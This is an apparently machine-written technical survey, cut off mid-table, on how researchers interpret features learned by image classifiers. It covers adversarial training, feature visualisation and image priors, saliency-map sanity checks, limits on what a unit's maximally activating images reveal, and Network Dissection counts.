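# Interpretability of the features that vision networks learn without explicit regularisation

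## What a vision network learns, and what it means to interpret it

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "dog" or "table lamp", computing thousands of intermediate numbers along the way. Researchers who work on the interpretability of vision networks try to find out what those numbers stand for, in terms that a person can understand and check. Engineers choose the network's layout and training goal, but an optimisation algorithm sets the rest, so nobody knows in advance whether a given number will track fur, wheels or some pattern that has no name.

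Most of this research has used convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, though transformers have since replaced them in some uses. A convolutional network is a chain of layers, each of which works on the output of the layers before it. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters. A 5 × 5 filter, for instance, is a grid of 25 weights, whereas a neuron connected to every pixel of a 100 × 100 image would need 10,000. The network slides the filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at each position, and adds up the products. These sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. The network then applies a simple non-linear function, usually one that sets negative values to zero. Pooling steps shrink the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers apply their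 filters to the maps from earlier ones, so they draw on increasingly wide areas of the image.

A *unit* is one neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one channel, which is a single filter together with the map it produces. The activations of all the units in a layer form a vector, the *representation* of the image at that layer. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) write R(x) for the representation of an image x at the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier. In ResNet-50, the network they used most, a standard input has 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and R(x) has 2,048. The final layer computes one score per class as a weighted sum, W R(x) + b, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

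A *direction* is a weighted combination of units within one layer, so each class score corresponds to one direction in R(x). A *feature* is a property of the input that the network computes, whether a single unit represents it or a direction across many units does. Usage varies, and the "features" that Engstrom and colleagues visualise are single components of R(x).

### What the training objective leaves open

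Standard training looks for the weights θ that make the average prediction error as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\,\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's prediction for an image x, y is the correct label, and $\ell$ is the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution from which labelled images come. Nobody has access to the whole of $\mathcal{D}$, so training instead minimises the average loss over a finite set of N images, as the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* explains (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020).

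R(x) does not appear in this formula. The loss depends on the network only through its predictions, so two networks with the same average error are equally good by this measure, even if a person could name every unit in one and none in the other.

It is easy to construct two networks that give the same class scores but differ in how legible their units are. If one unit responds to stripes and another to wheels, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives one unit that responds to both stripes and wheels and another that responds to the difference between them. Applying the opposite rotation to the weights that read these units leaves every class score unchanged, but the new units are harder to interpret because each mixes stripes and wheels.

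In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, using a version trained to classify scenes. The number of distinct human concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. With an extra matrix multiplication to undo the rotation, the rotated network makes the same predictions as the original.

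Hidden representations can differ by more than a rotation without changing the function a network computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives all the optimal solutions for a two-layer linear network, a model simple enough to solve exactly. If W₁ maps inputs to the hidden layer and W₂ maps the hidden layer to outputs, then for any invertible matrix Q the pair QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ computes the same function. The hidden layer can therefore look like almost anything. In one example, a network solves its task perfectly while its hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, trace the outline of an elephant. Networks with low error on new data or robustness to input noise still had this freedom, but robustness to noise in the weights restricted it. The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations suggest that the same holds in non-linear ones.

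Non-linear networks can also produce identical output with very different internal structures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that output the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search with no fixed target, and the other was trained by gradient descent, the usual method. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a single image can show a hidden unit's entire behaviour. The evolved network built the skull from orderly, reusable parts, while the network trained by gradient descent used redundant fragments that were entangled with one another. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy domain, and neither network classifies anything, so the comparison does not show how bad the problem is in an image classifier.

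The ties also affect behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks did equally well on ordinary test images but performed differently on stress tests designed to probe what they had learned. A training procedure that uses only average accuracy cannot distinguish such networks.

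Training still constrains which features a network learns. According to *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), a large family of classifiers arrives at the same representation up to a linear transformation, given unlimited data and computing power, and experiments with finite data show a similar tendency. But a rotation is a linear transformation, and randomly rotating AlexNet's units removed most of their concept matches. Something therefore made the trained units more interpretable than the rotated ones. Since the training objective does not favour either version, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the architecture or the optimisation algorithm.

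### Two meanings of "without explicit regularisation"

Regularisation means adding a constraint to an optimisation problem to steer it towards a preferred kind of solution. Vision research applies it to two optimisation problems, which are easy to confuse.

For the purposes of interpretability, a network is trained without explicit regularisation if its objective has no term that rewards robust, sparse or human-like features.

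The other kind of regularisation is applied after training, in feature visualisation, where a researcher synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or direction. The weights stay fixed and the optimisation changes the pixels. Without a constraint, this tends to produce something close to noise, so researchers usually add an *image prior*, which keeps the picture smooth or natural-looking. Engstrom and colleagues call this "explicit regularization at visualization time". Their experiments separate the two kinds of regularisation by showing pictures from an ordinary network with an image prior beside pictures from a specially trained network without one.

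A third usage comes from the study of generalisation, or why networks do well on images they have not seen. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, count three routine techniques as explicit regularisation: weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which switches off random activations during training; and data augmentation, which adds cropped or recoloured copies of the training images. By this definition, hardly any working vision network would count as unregularised. They also found that these techniques matter less than textbooks suggested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a version of the Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) argues that data augmentation should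 not be classed as explicit regularisation.

For questions about legibility, it makes sense to treat weight decay and augmentation as ordinary practice. The "standard" networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained for comparison used both, and nobody designed either technique to make units readable. Weight decay is not completely neutral, though. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, requiring the smallest possible weights determines which images have similar representations, and so rules out the elephant. But rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the size of the weights, so the penalty still doesn't determine what any single unit responds to.

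### Perturbations, and training against them

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, chosen to alter the network's output or its representation. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that changes too faint for a person to notice could do this in deep image classifiers. Two exact definitions are common. One is the smallest change that flips the predicted label. The other is the change that raises the loss most within a size limit ε. The limit can apply to the largest change in any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or to the length of the change as a vector (the ℓ2 norm).

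The word "chosen" matters most in this definition because, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out, it takes a great deal of random noise to fool most networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score to show how a small chosen change can fool a network that withstands much larger random noise.

Take a score that is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs, the number in a standard ResNet-50 image, with every weight equal to +0.01 or −0.01. Scale the inputs to run from 0 to 1 and let each one move by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. If every input moves in the direction that its weight favours, all the contributions have the same sign, and the score shifts by

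$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the signs of the moves are random, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015$$

The two changes are equally invisible, but the chosen one shifts the score 388 times as much as the random one. If the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a dog, the chosen change multiplies the odds by more than 360, while the random one changes them by about 1.5%.

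Real linear classifiers do fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. A chosen perturbation raised the error to 99%, though with a much larger and quite visible limit of 0.25 per pixel. They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions. That argument is less secure. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly by counting the linear pieces that a network's output passes through between an image and its perturbed version. If the linear explanation were right, both images should lie on one piece, but they did not, and the output had more breaks along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The worked example is best read as an account of how tiny changes add up across many inputs, not as a full explanation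 of why deep networks fail.

*Adversarial training* builds the perturbation into the objective. The usual form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\,\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every permitted perturbation, for instance all those that change no pixel value by more than ε. The inner maximisation searches $\mathcal{S}$ for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on a given image. An exact search is infeasible, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and brings the perturbation back into $\mathcal{S}$ if it has left. The outer minimisation then trains the weights as normal, but on the perturbed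 images instead of the originals.

A network that has gone through adversarial training is called *robust*, though its robustness is limited. The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 work classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack. Adversarial training also counts as explicit regularisation, because it adds a requirement beyond accuracy to the objective.

### When does a feature count as interpretable?

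Researchers have used several tests, and a feature can pass one and fail another.

Overlap with a labelled concept is the easiest measure to automate. Bau and colleagues collected images in which people had marked the regions showing each of more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects. For each unit, they compared the marked regions with the regions of highest activation (the top 0.5% of locations across the collection). The score is the area the two sets of regions share divided by the total area they cover. A unit that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector for the concept. This threshold is low, yet *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units exceed it, even in ResNet, the most interpretable architecture by this measure. Its more fundamental objection is that overlap shows that a unit is active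 where the concept appears, but not that the network uses the unit to detect that concept.

Another test is whether a person can recognise anything in the image synthesised for a unit. Standard networks do badly on this test. When Engstrom and colleagues maximised components of R(x) without an image prior, the resulting images mostly looked meaningless and often hardly differed from the starting image.

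Researchers can also test whether someone who has studied images that activate a unit strongly or weakly can predict which of two new images will activate it more. This test comes closest to the ordinary meaning of understanding, since a picture may look striking without helping a viewer predict how the unit will respond to other images.

The remaining test is whether a short description in words is accurate. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and asked whether a given phrase fitted most of them. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, 194 of 256 units had a human-written label that raters accepted. The overlap test can still give a poor label to a unit that is easy to describe. For those 194 units, a second group of raters accepted the human label 91% of the time and the overlap test's label 71% of the time. In the first layer the figures were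 82% and 37%. The 37% was largely because the concept collection had few suitable words for simple visual patterns.

The choice of test can reverse a conclusion. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images that most activate random directions to be as meaningful as those that most activate single units. On the overlap test, random directions did far worse than single units. The networks differed in their training images, which may explain some of the gap, but a claim that a feature is "interpretable" still means little unless it names the test.

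Researchers disagree about why so many features are hard to interpret. Some think single units already represent human concepts, so the main work is to find and name them. Others think concepts correspond to directions that many units share, with more features than units in a layer (superposition), so any one unit seems to respond to unrelated things. The least hopeful view is that networks trained only to predict labels rely on patterns that people cannot see, in which case choosing better directions would not make those patterns interpretable.

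## How features are made visible, and how far the pictures can be trusted

A unit's activation is a number, so all three accounts rely on methods that turn units and directions into pictures. Researchers can collect real images that activate a unit, synthesise an image that activates it, reconstruct an image from the network's representation of it, or map the pixels that influenced a response.

### Real images that activate a unit

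The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network, record one unit's activation on each, and look at the images that activate it most. For a convolutional unit, researchers often crop each image to the patch where the activation was strongest. The collection also contains images that activate the unit weakly or moderately. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, consider this a big advantage of real examples, because the top images may show only part of what a unit responds to.

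The images that activate a unit most strongly can mislead, because objects and backgrounds occur together in photographs. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, the top images for a unit that responds to grass may all contain cows, and a viewer could easily conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Feature visualisation avoids this problem, at least in principle, because it builds an image from scratch and makes only those changes that raise the activation. Olah and colleagues argue that it therefore separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. The basic technique is called activation maximisation, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes its update rule as

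$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on image x, and η is the step size. The derivative gives the change in each pixel that would raise the activation fastest. The process usually starts from random noise and repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times. It finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

The target f can be one neuron at one position, a whole channel, a direction, or a class score. Olah and colleagues got better pictures of classes by maximising the score before the softmax than by maximising the probability after it. The usual explanation is that lowering the scores of other classes is often the easiest way to raise a class's probability, and this adds nothing recognisable to the picture.

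Without an image prior, gradient ascent on a standard network produces mostly noise. The linear score used earlier to illustrate adversarial perturbations shows how this can happen. Its gradient with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, so gradient ascent adds the pattern of weights to the image. Ten of that example's tiny steps raise the score by 59, although no input changes by more than 4% of its range. If the signs of the weights have no visible pattern, neither will the picture. A recognisable object would require large, coordinated changes, and the objective doesn't reward those more than thousands of tiny ones.

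*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) attributes the problem more generally to the huge number of possible images, a great many of which satisfy the objective without being recognisable.

The network's layout also contributes to the noise. Many convolutional layers move their filters two pixels at a time instead of one. Along a row, a filter three pixels wide then covers every second pixel twice and the others once. The gradient reaches the pixels through these overlaps, so it tends to be larger at some points of a regular grid, and repeated gradient ascent prints the grid onto the image. Pooling has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation but say that they do not fully understand the noise, which they see as closely related to adversarial examples. In very long runs, some of what the unit detects also appears,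 beneath high-frequency patterns.

### Reconstructing an image from its representation

Representation inversion uses the same machinery with a different target. It starts from a random image and changes the pixels until the representation matches that of a given image x₀, for instance by solving

$$\min_x \; \lVert R(x) - R(x_0) \rVert^2$$

The result indicates which information about x₀ survives at that layer. If the network has discarded the colour of a wall, the reconstructed wall can be any colour. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) inverted the penultimate layer of a vision transformer to see what the earlier layers had discarded. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them together.

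Inversion without an image prior also tends to give unrecognisable images. With a prior, however, a sharp detail in the reconstruction may come from either R(x₀) or the prior's bias towards natural-looking images.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map, or saliency map, marks the parts of one image that influenced a response, but it does not identify which features in those parts mattered. For example, a map that highlights a dog's head does not show whether the network used the ears, the fur or the outline.

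The plainest map is the input gradient, the derivative of an output S with respect to each pixel. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. Integrated gradients, a related method, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image x̄, such as a black one, to the real image x:

$$E(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

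Averaging gradients helps when the output has levelled off, because a pixel that contributed strongly can then have a gradient near zero. Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is computed, discarding negative values as the signal passes back through the network. Grad-CAM produces coarser maps from the gradient of a class score with respect to the last convolutional layer.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on anything the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compared the new maps with the originals. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map however much of the network was random, so the outlines it shows cannot be evidence of learned features. An edge detector,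 which involves no training, produced very similar pictures to those from guided backpropagation.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input were harder to judge by eye. In maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. Multiplying by the input explains much of this. Where the image is black, the product is zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of a bright object on a dark background survives in any network. The signs of the values did change, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person looking at the overall shape would not notice.

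In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, even though the labels were unrelated to the digits.

The verdict on guided backpropagation is less settled than these results suggest. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on composite images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new transformer-based method, whose maps changed a great deal when the weights were random. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it is correct, and nobody has a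 correct map to compare it with.

### What each image prior does

To get a recognisable image from a standard network, researchers restrict the search. A common way to write this is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda P(x)$$

where P(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other priors alter the steps of the search or limit the images it can reach.

Frequency penalties target the noise directly. Total variation, for example, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both also suppress edges, which are high-frequency patterns that the network may use. A bilateral filter reduces this damage by smoothing the image while preserving its edges.

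With random transformations, the image must keep activating the unit when it moves slightly. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again, with new random values at each of 2,560 steps. A pattern that works only when its pixels line up exactly with the network's filters then adds little to the activation, while an ear can still activate the unit after moving three pixels.

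Optimisation in a decorrelated basis changes the coordinates used to search for an image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so pixels work poorly as independent coordinates. The Fourier transform instead describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Natural images have more energy at low frequencies, and the method rescales the coordinates to match.

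Let the strength of one wave in the image be wz, where w is a fixed scale and the optimiser adjusts z. If g is the gradient with respect to the wave's strength, the gradient with respect to z is wg. A plain ascent step of size η changes z by ηwg and the wave's strength by ηw²g. A broad wave with ten times the scale of a fine one therefore changes 100 times as much for the same gradient. The scaling does not move the maxima, but the search reaches different ones or reaches them sooner. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. The pictures kept improving with more steps, which suggests faster progress, but the method also reduced noise with all the other constraints turned off.

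Learned image generators are the most restrictive kind of prior. A generator is a second network trained on real photographs to turn a short code into a realistic image. The optimiser adjusts the code instead of the pixels, so it can only consider images that the generator can produce.

The stronger the prior, the harder it is to tell which parts of a picture came from the network under study. A generator that has seen many photographs of dogs may draw a complete dog for a unit that responds only to fur, and the picture would look more convincing than an accurate one. Olah and colleagues describe the methods as a spectrum that runs from adversarial examples, at the unconstrained end, to real images. Real images bring back the problem of correlated features, such as the grass that appears with a cow. Robust networks partly avoid this trade-off because they yield recognisable images without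 a prior, but they differ from the standard networks whose features researchers want to understand.

### Attempts to reach deeper networks

Fourier-based visualisation worked well on the networks of 2017 but poorly on later, deeper ones. Fel and colleagues used a vision transformer to visualise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Images from older networks such as VGG did not have this excess.

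Their remedy was magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO. Every wave in the Fourier description of an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases, because in experiments people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. Fixing the magnitudes also prevents high-frequency energy from building up, however long the optimisation runs. MACO needed two random transformations, cropping and added noise, while the comparison method used ten.

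Fel and colleagues scored the images in three ways. Plausibility measures how far a visualisation lies from real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of visualisations with a set of real images, and lower is better. Transferability is the share of visualisations that other classifiers assign to the intended class. MACO did better than the Fourier method on every score, but the margins varied widely. For one transformer the FID fell only from 258 to 242, while VGG16's accuracy on visualisations made from a ResNet rose from 20% to 90%.

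In one study, 174 people had to choose which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would activate a unit more. People who had seen MACO pictures did significantly better than those who had seen Fourier pictures. The Fourier pictures gave no significant advantage over no pictures.

In a further experiment on a transformer called FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and then the noise. The class score of the images rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the FID worsened from 208 to 325, so the images that activated the target more strongly looked less natural. They acknowledge that realism does not guarantee a good explanation. If a network relies on some unnatural pattern, an accurate picture of it may have to depart from the natural spectrum and would then score badly on all three measures.

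*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations are distributed like those of real reference images, instead of maximising an activation. The references are either photographs of a class or the real patches that most activate a unit. VITAL compares the distributions within each channel at several layers by sorting the two sets of values and pairing them by rank. For example, if a channel has the values 5, 1 and 3 on the synthetic image and 9, 0 and 2 on the reference, the pairs are 5 with 9, 3 with 2, and 1 with 0, and the mean squared difference is 6. An image covered with repeated eyes would have too many high values in an eye-detecting channel, so the method discourages the repetition that is common in older visualisations.

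For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit. Without this weighting, the picture for a unit that detects animal ears might include grass because the reference photographs contain it.

The evaluation tested whether the visualised network and CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, each assigned the pictures to their intended classes. The results below are for ResNet-50.

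| Method | Correct according to the visualised network | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that also matches activation statistics. MACO's 29.4% is surprisingly low given the high transferability that Fel and colleagues reported. The two evaluations used different ResNet versions and image sizes, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that such scores depend heavily on the set-up.

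Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well pictures matched a word, rate how well they matched the images that activate a unit, and describe pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks, but none required people to predict a unit's response. VITAL is also designed to produce pictures that resemble its reference images, which partly accounts for high resemblance scores, and using references brings back some of the ambiguity of real examples. Relevance weighting reduces that ambiguity only to the extent that the underlying attribution method is accurate.

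Another approach leaves the image unconstrained and changes how the gradient is calculated. In the usual calculation, a unit with a slightly negative input passes back nothing, and a pooling step passes the signal only to the location with the largest value. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) replaces these all-or-nothing gates with gradual ones during the backward calculation, without changing the network's predictions. On a standard ResNet-50, ten steps with the modified gradient added ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without an ostrich, while ordinary gradient ascent mostly added noise.

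If this result holds up, the noise in standard visualisations comes partly from how researchers compute the gradient, so it is weaker evidence that the features are unrecognisable. But the images start as photographs, which already have natural structure, and the softened signal is no longer the network's exact gradient. Guided backpropagation also changed the backward calculation, and it produced clean pictures that hardly depended on the network's weights. Satkiewicz and colleagues report better scores than gradient ascent on five automatic measures of attribution quality, but none of these measures tests whether a viewer can predict the network's behaviour.

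### One picture for a unit with several triggers

Gradient ascent normally produces a single image, but many units respond to more than one kind of thing. The ImageNet class "grocery store", for example, includes shopfronts, checkouts and close-ups of fruit, and a single optimised image may mix fragments of all of them. Running the process again often doesn't help. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which different random starting images usually led to the same final image.

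Their own method sorts the triggers before drawing them. For a class in a version of AlexNet, they computed a representation of each of the roughly 1,300 training images near the end of the network and used these representations to group the images into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images closest to the centre of each cluster and started gradient ascent from the blurry result. For the bell pepper unit, this produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Some pictures made for the grocery-store unit looked so much like fruit that the network classified them more confidently as "fig" or "custard apple" than as a grocery store.

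The clusters come from real images, so this method can miss a trigger that the collection does not contain. Olah and colleagues instead optimised several images at once and added a term that penalised similarity between them. For one unit this produced different kinds of balls, and for another it produced cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. A unit that responds to peppers of several colours still fits one description, but one that responds to both cats and cars does not, and a researcher who had seen only a cat-like picture would have had a badly incomplete idea of it. The diversity term can also introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

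### Does the network process the pictures like real images?

A feature visualisation is supposed to explain how a network processes natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore reasoned in *Don't trust your eyes* that a good visualisation of the class "cat" should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

They tested this on Inception-V1, using pictures made by the method of Olah and colleagues. They chose units in the last layer because each corresponds to a known class. At every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. They scaled the correlations so that 1 was the level for pairs of photographs from the same class and 0 was the level for pairs from different classes. They then compared photographs with the synthesised pictures for the same class.

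The score was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. There, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the synthesised cat as to a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a picture can have unusual colours or textures and still show the right object. But the low scores continued into the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units for parts of objects. Any unfamiliar kind of image might also score badly, so Geirhos and colleagues tested photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections resembled one another far more than the synthesised images resembled ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the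 low scores, although the synthesised images may be much stranger than either collection.

The experiment covers one network, one visualisation method and a random sample of ten classes. It is unknown whether MACO pictures would pass the check. VITAL pictures would probably do better, because VITAL pushes intermediate activations towards those of real images, but for the same reason passing would be weaker evidence that they can be trusted. Geirhos and colleagues treat passing their check as necessary but not sufficient. For example, if a unit responds to grass and its picture shows a realistic cow in a field, the picture would pass but still mislead.

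People with access to a network can also alter it to make its visualisations or attribution maps misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to help. They model a unit as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A viewer sees the images with the highest and lowest activations and knows those two values, f_max and f_min. The viewer may also know what general type of function f is. The viewer must then predict f(x) for any other image x.

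A viewer who always guesses halfway between f_min and f_max will never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem shows that, for many types of function, no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. For every f and every prediction rule D, the same type contains a function f′ with exactly the same visualisations, for which

$$\max_x \; |f'(x) - D(x)| \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min})$$

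An image with only two pixels, a and b, is enough to show the problem. Take two units:

$$f_1 = 0.9a - 0.1b + 0.1 \qquad\qquad f_2 = 0.1a - 0.9b + 0.9$$

The units f₁ and f₂ both have their maximum of 1 when pixel a is white and pixel b is black, and their minimum of 0 when a is black and b is white. Perfect visualisations of the two units would therefore be identical. Yet on an all-white image f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1, because the first unit depends mostly on a and the second mostly on b. The pictures show whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the activation, but not by how much.

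The half-range result holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained to minimise average error, for functions made of linear pieces, and for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, the best guarantee is an error of a quarter of the range. For almost all of these types, a viewer cannot even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum, unless they know that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next. Predictions are fully reliable only for constant functions and linear functions of a single input, and no unit in a vision network is that simple.

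The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. It requires good predictions for every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like static, from a viewer who knows only the extremes and the type of function. Real viewers also know something about photographs and about what the network learned to classify. People can predict the responses of some units from synthesised pictures better than chance. This is compatible with the theorem, because a viewer's guesses can suit the units that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they admit that how often training produces them is an open problem.

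The theorem applies to a unit's most activating photographs as well as to synthesised images. Two functions can have the same top ten images and differ almost everywhere else, so no collection of extreme examples can prove what a unit does.

It does suggest that units which behave more like linear functions should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units for which they had human interpretability scores. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the ascent were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score. A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, showed almost no correlation with the score (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

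### Pictures as hypotheses

Olah and colleagues, who defend feature visualisation, wrote that it will never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own, and they presented it as one tool among several. On this view, researchers use a picture to form a hypothesis about a unit, then test the hypothesis by other means.

In one of their examples, the first optimised image for a unit in Inception-V1 seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with two eyes and downward curves. A more varied set included some images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the texture of fur instead. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this. One showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

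Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and they advise researchers always to combine it with other methods, including real images. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust a picture before anyone has tested it. Olah and colleagues believed that optimisation isolates what causes a unit to respond, but that cause may operate only in synthesised images. The picture alone does not show whether photographs activate the unit for the same reason.

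## The view that single units carry human concepts

Networks trained only to predict labels often develop units that respond to things people have words for. In one network trained to classify scenes, unit 150 of the last convolutional layer responds to aeroplanes. The training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not aeroplanes, and photographs of those places don't always contain one. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had not trained on. Applying a threshold to the unit's activation separated the two aeroplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would score 50%.

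If the most optimistic account of vision networks is right, unit 150 is nothing unusual.

### Counting concepts with Network Dissection

A large network has thousands of units, so a researcher can always find a few impressive ones. Network Dissection, the overlap test that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks every unit in the same way. It enlarges the unit's activation maps to the size of the labelled images and marks the region M where the activation is in its top 0.5%. For each of 1,197 concepts, it then compares M with L, the pixels that carry the concept's label, and adds up the areas over the whole collection:

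$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

Each unit gets only the label of its best match, and only if that match scores above 0.04. The count for a layer is the number of distinct concepts that match at least one unit, so several dog detectors count once.

If the two regions have the same area, a score of 0.04 means they share just under 8% of it. That is a weak match, but two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score only about 0.0025. Differences in size also lower the score. If cars cover more than 25 times the area of M, even a unit that is active only on cars can't pass. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

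The kind of concept changes with depth. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the units in a scene-trained AlexNet for which human raters had accepted a written description:

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with an accepted description | Colour or texture | Material | Object, part or scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 0 | 2 |
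| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 2 | 137 |
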